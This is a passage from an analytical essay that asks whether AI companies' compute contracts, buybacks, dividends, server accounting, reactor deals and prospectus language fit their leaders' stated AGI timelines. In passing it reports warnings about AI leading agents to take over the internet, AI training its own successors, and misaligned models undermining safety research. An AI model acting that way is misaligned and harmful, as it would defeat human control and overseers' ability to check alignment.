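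Waiting is still better if the site will be available next year, but another company may take the site or its power connection. Securing the building first is better than waiting if the chance of such a loss exceeds 36%, compared with 73% for building everything at once. Anthropic has good reason to fear losing sites because it has often had more demand than compute and admits that it has underestimated its needs in the past.

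The option is worth more when the future is less certain. If the data center might be worth 220 or nothing, securing the building first is worth about 42, while building everything at once is still worth only 10. A leader who was sure the chips would be worth buying would gain nothing by waiting to order them. Anthropic's policy therefore fits poorly with "very high conviction" about the next few years, but it fits Amodei's even odds on one to three years. Someone who expected AGI in the 2040s might follow the same policy, because they would also be unsure of next year's demand.

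Having an empty data center does not lock in a price for the chips that will fill it. If AGI began to look close, companies would rush to buy chips, and Anthropic might have to pay far more or wait. It has reduced this risk by using four families of chips and agreeing to buy more Google-designed ones from 2028. But once it leases chips from Broadcom, it has to pay for them for five years. The lenders release their money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, which protects them but does not give Anthropic the right to back out.

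### The exit from the SpaceX contracts

The SpaceX contracts look like the most flexible of Anthropic's large commitments. The periods in which neither side can give notice end in January and March 2027, so Anthropic could be out of both by the end of May. At the full price of $3.1 billion a month, it would pay at most about $19 billion from December through May, out of a possible $120.5 billion.

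But SpaceX can leave on the same terms. Cape Fear Advisors report that Musk wrote in May that SpaceX had asked for the short contract term. If weak demand makes compute plentiful, Anthropic can leave and rent more cheaply elsewhere. But if strong demand makes compute scarce, SpaceX can end the contracts or demand a higher price, at the time when a company expecting AGI would most need the chips.

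SpaceX probably supplies most of Anthropic's short-term compute. Its largest customer paid it $5.03 billion in the third quarter, almost exactly what Anthropic spent on short-term compute, and Bloomberg reported that this customer is Anthropic. If so, SpaceX could withdraw compute that made up about half of Anthropic's bill, with only 90 days' notice after the fixed periods end. Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as it becomes available.

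### The twenty-year terms

Some of Anthropic's power and data center arrangements have initial terms of 20 years, with payments that rise each year. According to Global Data Center Hub, they require Anthropic to pay for compute whether or not it uses it, and to cover fuel costs without a cap. Some sites will have their own gas-fired power plants. Anthropic has also guaranteed up to $500 million of another company's power contract.

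These terms mainly secure access to power at a particular place and time. They do little to hedge against AGI coming late, because a hedge should pay off when the rest of the business does badly. If demand for AI collapsed, Anthropic would still owe the payments, and other AI companies would have little use for its surplus power. The terms also don't protect Anthropic against expensive gas, since it pays for the fuel.

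That access may be worth the price. A gas plant's developer has to borrow money and repay it over decades, so it wants a customer for just as long. At an assumed $80 per megawatt-hour, a gigawatt of compute running all year would use about $700 million of electricity. If Anthropic needed the power for only five years but had to pay for twenty, it would in effect pay about 2.4 times the price for the years it used, or $1.7 billion a year.

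The extra $1 billion is small compared with the $20 billion to $30 billion of revenue that a gigawatt of compute could support, assuming Amodei's cost of $10 billion to $15 billion and $2 of revenue per dollar spent. A company that expected AGI in three years could therefore sensibly sign a twenty-year contract if it had no faster way to get the power, even if it thought the power would be worthless afterward. A company that expected steady growth for decades could sensibly sign the same contract.

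This defense applies much better to electricity than to compute. Committing to pay for a gigawatt of compute for twenty years would cost more than ten times as much as committing to pay for the electricity to run it, so a compute buyer would risk heavy losses if demand disappeared.

Shorter terms are sometimes available. At Lake Mariner, one of the sites for Anthropic's chips, its supplier Fluidstack has a ten-year lease with two five-year extension options, so it can leave after ten years or stay for up to twenty. The right to leave could save a good deal of money, since years eleven to twenty make up about 31% of the present value of a level twenty-year contract at an 8% discount rate. If Anthropic could have had similar terms elsewhere at little extra cost, it would be harder to argue that it had to make firm twenty-year commitments to get scarce power.

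Anthropic's annual payments are smaller after 2030 than before. About $449 billion is due from 2031 to 2045, an average of $30 billion a year, which is less than half of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. If its contracts bankrupt the company, they will most likely do so before 2031, when the annual payments are almost four times as large.

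## Actions that remain hard to reconcile with short timelines

A twenty-year power contract costs little compared with what the chips it powers can earn, so even a leader who expects AGI in three years can sensibly sign one. Other choices are harder to defend because they send money out of the company while it is short of chips, pay off only in the 2030s, or seem out of proportion to the dangers that leaders describe.

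### Cash for shareholders while compute is scarce

A company that expects AGI soon and can't get enough chips should presumably spend its spare cash on getting more. In the first nine months of 2025, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle instead spent $81.8 billion on share buybacks and $33.9 billion on dividends (李, 2026, *微软等五大科技巨头因AI开支大砍八成回购 股东回报比例创至少15年新低*). The buybacks alone equaled almost 30% of their capital expenditure.

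Alphabet spent $45.7 billion on buybacks in 2025, down from $62.2 billion in 2024, according to the investor site Webull. In 2026, its subsidiary Google was so short of compute that it rented chips from SpaceX for roughly $800 million a month. Alphabet's 2025 buybacks would have covered that rent for nearly five years.

The conflict between buybacks and belief in short timelines mostly disappeared in 2026. Over the first nine months of the year, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle cut buybacks by 83%, to $13.6 billion, and doubled capital expenditure to $556.9 billion, more than their operations brought in. Alphabet and Meta bought back nothing. Reuters calculated that the five companies paid out only 9.3% of their operating cash flow to shareholders, the lowest share in at least 15 years, according to 东方财富网's *回购金额骤降83%！微软、谷歌、亚马逊、Meta、甲骨文曝出大消息* (2026). A company that believed in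 short timelines would have made this change, but so would one whose cloud demand exceeded its capacity.

Microsoft made nearly all the remaining buybacks, including $4.4 billion in the quarter that ended in September. It also cut its planned 2026 capital expenditure by $5 billion because, as Fitzgerald reports, outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. If a company can't get more compute delivered, a buyback doesn't reduce the number of chips it receives in the short run.

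A buyback can even be a bet on AGI. Suppose a company's leader thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will arrive within three years and make the company four times as valuable, and otherwise expects no change. The shares' expected value in three years is then 2.5 times their current price, a return of about 36% a year. For a leader who believes this, buying back shares is a good use of any money that can't buy compute.

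Dividends are harder to defend because the money leaves the company. A company that expected AGI soon and had to save cash would cut its dividend first and keep buying back its cheap shares. The five companies did the opposite and raised dividends by 9%, to $37.0 billion. At Amodei's price of $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt, the $37.0 billion would have paid for 2.5 to 3.7 gigawatts of compute for a year.

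None of the five replies explains why a company that expects AGI soon would pay a dividend. A dividend earns no revenue and doesn't help hold off a rival, and a company worried about late AGI or slow sales should keep the cash. The most likely reason for paying one is that investors treat dividends as a long-term promise and punish companies that cut them. This reason is unrelated to AGI, but it would also affect a company that expects AGI soon.

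### Servers that last six years

In 2022, Microsoft began spreading a server's cost over six years instead of four, and Alphabet did the same in 2023. A critic might ask how a server can stay useful for six years if AGI is three years away.

Whether a six-year server life is consistent with short timelines depends on what old chips earn after AGI. If AGI made them worthless and had a hazard rate of 25% a year, a six-year server would have an expected life of only about 3.1 years. Four of these companies plan to invest roughly $730 billion in 2026. If half of that goes to servers, the shorter life would raise the yearly depreciation charge from about $61 billion to $118 billion. The companies therefore have a strong reason to prefer the six-year life, whatever they believe about timelines.

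But a leader who thought AGI would make chips worthless should not have bought them. At that hazard rate, the five-year cluster in the earlier example breaks even only if it still earns about 60% of its yearly return after AGI. Anyone who bought the chips expecting them to pay off therefore expects them to stay in use after AGI, and their accounting life follows from the same expectation.

Auditors also want evidence for a server's useful life, such as how long earlier servers stayed in service, and a chief executive's hunch about AGI would not count for much. If the chips lose their value early, the company can write them down then. A company that expects AGI soon is therefore about as likely to assume a six-year life as one that doesn't. The assumed life matters much more for judging whether data centers will pay for themselves, because, as Wang and Chen (2026) note in *Boom, Bubble, or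 Buildout?*, estimates of payback depend on the useful lives an analyst assumes.

A company that tells investors its servers will earn money for six years can't also say that it has to keep buying because last year's chips are already useless.

### Slower growth in a bold company's prospectus

Amodei has publicly forecast trillions of dollars in AI revenue before 2030. In September 2026 he warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

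Anthropic was more cautious with investors. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic’s Rapid But Slowing Growth Could Weigh on IPO Valuation* that the company presented rapid but slowing growth at a private meeting before its share sale. Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom*, quotes the company's warning in its prospectus that revenue "may grow more slowly than expected or decline" if its marketing fails.

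Slowing growth conflicts less with short timelines than it seems to. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about thirteen times that of the same period a year earlier, according to a CNBC report quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). If revenue kept growing that fast from the third quarter's annual rate of $68 billion, it would exceed $11 trillion in two years, over a third of US output, so even an optimist has to forecast a slowdown. Anthropic needs to grow only about 2.3-fold a year to reach $1 trillion in annual revenue by the end of 2029, and in the third quarter it was still growing at a pace equivalent to 4.7-fold a year.

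Securities law explains most of the remaining difference in tone. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a prospectus that misstates or leaves out something important, and the company is liable even if the mistake was innocent. Its directors and the banks that sell the shares can be liable too, unless they show they took reasonable care. Congress later gave companies some protection for honest forecasts that turn out wrong, but it excluded initial public offerings.

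A forecast of $1 trillion would expose Anthropic to lawsuits if it proved wrong, while a gloomy warning carries little legal risk. A leader would therefore leave the forecast out of the company's guidance whether they sincerely expected $1 trillion or had made the figure up for a podcast. Cautious guidance of this kind has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it is very weak evidence of what the leader believes.

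### How the prospectus treats extinction

The same law encourages companies to list every danger they can think of. Ortutay counts 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page prospectus, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages in SpaceX's. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts them at 69,800 words, more than four times as many as Meta's, and finds no modern precedent for warnings this extreme. The warnings include the possibility that AI poses "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

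Mowshowitz nonetheless complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it downplays the danger to sound like a normal company. He and Mills are measuring different things, since the list of risks is very long but little of it concerns extinction.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. That risk alone should lower the expected value of a share by 10% to 25%, which matters more to an investor than whether Anthropic can build a good sales force.

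The law does not require Anthropic to state how likely a catastrophe is. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to sue a company that had understated the risk. A smaller catastrophe would leave many people able to sue, and Anthropic warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the losses.

But Anthropic had no legal reason to keep the passage short, since more warnings generally protect a company better. Mowshowitz's explanation that it wanted to look normal to investors is more plausible. This may cast doubt on how seriously Anthropic takes the danger, but it is weak evidence about when Anthropic expects AGI, since someone can expect AGI in two years and think it will probably go well.

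The brevity is strangest given Anthropic's plan to keep up with rivals by having its AI help build its successors. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Axios in May 2026 that there was a better than 60% chance of an AI fully training its successor by the end of 2028. *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that this could increase the risk of people losing control. Anthropic is telling investors that its success depends on a development that would increase the danger, and its prospectus adds that AI might progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

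The plan is at least consistent with a short timeline. A company that privately expected AGI in the 2040s would take a legal risk by telling investors that it had to automate its own research to stay competitive.

### Spending on safety

A leader who expects AGI soon and thinks it could kill everyone should spend heavily and early on preventing that. At a hazard rate of 25%, safety research that takes three years to become useful has a 53% chance of being too late.

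Even purely self-interested shareholders would have reason to pay to reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Garfinkle gives Anthropic's value before the listing as $965 billion. At that valuation, reducing the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth almost $10 billion to its owners. Nobody knows whether $10 billion would buy such a reduction, and some of the danger comes from other companies' models. But Anthropic has $131 billion in hand and could afford to spend that much trying.

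Outsiders can't easily check whether it does. Safety work is hard to price because the same researchers often work on both safety and ordinary development, and the same chips are often used for both.

Rivalry might excuse a company for spending too little on safety. Amodei has called on the industry to slow down, but Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not do so alone. Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, and it wants the more burdensome measures to apply to everyone. A sincere leader would behave this way in the two-firm game, where a company that holds back alone gets nothing. However, rivalry is a much better excuse for not slowing down than for underfunding safety research, because a company can pay for more research without delaying its next model, provided it has the people and chips.

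Waiting might also make sense if AI will soon do the research more cheaply. Nolan quotes Anthropic's statement that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". But Anthropic warns that misaligned models could undermine that work, and that it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned. A leader who believes those warnings should want people to do much of the research before that happens.

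OpenAI provides a clearer case. In July 2023 it promised 20% of the compute it had secured to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI, to be used over four years. It disbanded the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that month that the team had never received its share. Competition with rivals does little to explain this, because the promised compute became a smaller share of OpenAI's total as the company grew. If the total tripled every year, the promised amount would be less than 1% of it after three years.

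Breaking the promise is still better evidence of how much OpenAI worried about superintelligence than of when it expected superintelligence to arrive. A leader might have dropped the project because they thought superintelligence was decades away, or because they thought it was close but would be easy to control.

### Whose beliefs a company's actions show

A chief executive needs the agreement of directors, finance officers and lenders, and many of them probably expect AGI later than the chief executive does or haven't considered it. The test so far has ignored these differences by assuming that a company has a single view of AGI timelines.

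Suppose the chief executive wants to order $300 billion of compute a year, the board would accept $200 billion, and lenders will finance $100 billion. The company orders $100 billion. The lenders' limit determines the size of the order, so the order gives outsiders little evidence about the chief executive's timeline.

Divided authority explains some actions much better than others. A chief executive needs outsiders' consent to borrow, sell shares or get a power plant built, but can usually launch an app or give a safety team more chips without it. Divided authority is therefore a poor excuse for OpenAI's broken promise of computing power for its safety team.

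Whether shareholder pressure explains a dividend also depends on who holds the votes. Alphabet and Meta both began paying dividends in 2024, when their founders already held a majority of the votes. The founders may have wanted to please other shareholders, but they did not have to. Shareholder pressure is a better explanation at Microsoft, where no one holds a majority.

Anthropic's founders hold a slim majority of votes, but a separate trust fills most of the board seats. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, and the trust's designers wanted them to have expertise in subjects such as AI safety and national security. Mowshowitz adds that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Shareholders who expect an ordinary future therefore have little direct power over Anthropic, though the company still has to persuade people to lend it money and buy its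 shares.

If a company defends its orders as a compromise among people with different timelines, it concedes that its leader's forecast is one person's opinion, and a government should not treat that forecast as the company's own.

### Whether the replies can excuse anything

A defender can use the five replies in 31 combinations, and can also appeal to securities law and cautious lenders. If a defender could excuse every action this way, the replies would explain nothing. Two constraints prevent this.

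Replies used together must be consistent with each other and with the leader's other statements. A leader can't justify a prepaid power plant by assuming that interest rates will stay low after AGI, then justify long fixed-rate loans by assuming that rates will rise sharply. A leader also can't assume that customers will take five years to adopt AGI when ordering compute, but only one year when forecasting unemployment.

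Second, a defense of an investment must be consistent with the probabilities the leader has stated. A chief executive who sees a 90% chance of AGI within ten years can hedge against the other 10%, but should spend only what a one-in-ten risk justifies. This constraint has little force against leaders who never give odds, such as Altman. It is a little unfair that Amodei is easier to criticize because he does give them.

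Adding replies strengthens a defense when any one of them would be enough, and weakens it when all of them must hold. If any one of three independent reasons would lead a company to act, and each has a 30% chance of applying, the chance that at least one applies is 66%. But if the company would act only when three independent conditions all hold, and each has a 70% chance, the chance falls to 34%. If an insincere company would act with probability 0.7, the likelihood ratio in the second case is about 0.49. Even with this defense, an observer who was 50% confident that the company was sincere should drop to 33% after seeing it act.

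### A reactor due in 2035

Contracts for new nuclear reactors are a good test of both constraints. In October 2024 Google agreed to buy 500 megawatts from reactors planned by the developer Kairos Power, the first by 2030 and the rest through 2035. Amazon and another developer, X-energy, aim for more than five gigawatts by 2039. In January 2026 Meta backed two TerraPower reactors that could start as early as 2032, and it gained rights to power from up to six more by 2035. Four months earlier, Zuckerberg had worried that superintelligence might be possible in three years, which would be about four years before the first of Meta's reactors could start.

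None of these companies' leaders has given odds as precise as Amodei's, so suppose a leader who shares his highest estimate, a 95% chance of AGI within ten years, signs a contract in early 2026. The reactor starts at the end of 2035 and supplies power for twenty years at a fixed price, which the company pays as the power arrives. For simplicity, assume that if AGI has not arrived by the time the reactor starts, it does not arrive during those twenty years, and the power is worth 1.2 times its price.

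The revenue argument doesn't justify the reactor, because the reactor can't help the company earn anything before 2035. Rivalry is also a weak justification. There is a 95% chance that the race to AGI will be over before the reactor starts, and securing electricity before a competitor does is useful only if electricity is still valuable.

A diffusion lag would have to be very long to reconcile the reactor with short timelines. Under Amodei's slowest combination, AGI takes three years and large revenue takes five more, arriving in early 2034. AGI might take longer, but a 95% chance within ten years implies a hazard rate of about 30% a year, if the rate is constant, and so only a 22% chance that AGI takes more than five years. Even with a five-year lag, which Amodei doubted, the reactor would most likely start operating after the large revenue arrived.

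Hedging is a weak justification for the reactor contract, because this leader sees only a 5% chance that AGI will arrive after 2035. If the power were worthless after AGI, it would have to be worth twenty times its price in the remaining cases for the contract to break even. If it were worth 1.2 times its price in those cases, breaking even would require an 83% chance that AGI had not arrived by 2035.

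That leaves the reply that capital keeps its value. With *P* for the chance that AGI arrives before the reactor starts, the contract breaks even when:

1.2 × (1 − *P*) + 1.2 × *m* × *P* = 1

| Chance of AGI before the reactor starts | *m* needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 80% | 0.79 |
| 95% | 0.82 |

Here *m* is the value of electricity after AGI as a share of its value without AGI. At 95%, the leader has to believe that *m* will be at least 82% from 2035 to 2055. Without the hedge the figure would be 83%, so hedging makes almost no difference.

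Such a belief is reasonable, because AGI would run on electricity and might make it scarcer. But not every leader can hold it, since Altman predicted in *The Gentle Singularity* that energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. If he is right, a company that has agreed to pay a fixed price for power until 2055 will probably overpay.

Paying in advance would be harder to justify. If interest rates rose from 8% to 35% after three years, as they might in Maresca's model, a dollar invested elsewhere in 2026 would grow to about $10 by the end of 2035. Under its agreement with a third developer, Oklo, Meta can prepay for some of the power.

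Most of these contracts probably cost much less than the headlines suggest. A company that pays only for delivered power owes little if the reactor is never finished, and it can decline its options on later reactors. A leader with a short timeline might sign because the commitment is small, or because a famous customer helps a developer raise money. A leader with a long timeline would have the same reasons and would also expect to use the power, so they are more likely to sign.

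### Verdicts on twelve actions

In the table, an action is explained if a sincere leader who believed the stated odds would probably take it. It is partly explained if the defense needs a further assumption that the leader has not clearly made, and unexplained if the best available defense fails. An unexplained action doesn't prove insincerity, because a leader who expects AGI decades from now might be just as unlikely to take it.

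| Action | Best reply | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ads in ChatGPT | Revenue pays for compute | Explained | They earn quickly, though AGI must be at least a year or two away |
| Buying a device company | Revenue pays for compute | Unexplained | Sales would probably start too late |
| Ordering less compute than forecasts suggest | Hedging against a late AGI | Explained | It fits even odds on one to three years, but not "very high conviction" |
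| Renting compute to rivals | Revenue pays for compute | Partly explained | The rent must fund a real attempt to catch up |
| Twenty-year power terms | Revenue pays for compute | Explained | A few years of use can repay the whole contract |
| A hundred-year bond | Capital keeps its value | Explained | The borrower gains if AGI raises interest rates |
| Share buybacks in 2025 | None of the five | Partly explained | A believer should find the shares cheap, but could have ordered more compute |
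| Dividends | None of the five | Unexplained | Only investors' expectations account for them |
| Six-year lives for servers | Capital keeps its value | Explained | The decision to buy the chips implies the same belief |
| Cautious guidance to investors | None of the five | Explained | Securities law penalizes bold forecasts |
| A reactor due in 2035 | Capital keeps its value | Partly explained | Electricity must keep most of its worth for decades |
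| Dropping a promise of compute for safety | Rivals force the spending | Unexplained | The promise was becoming cheaper to keep |
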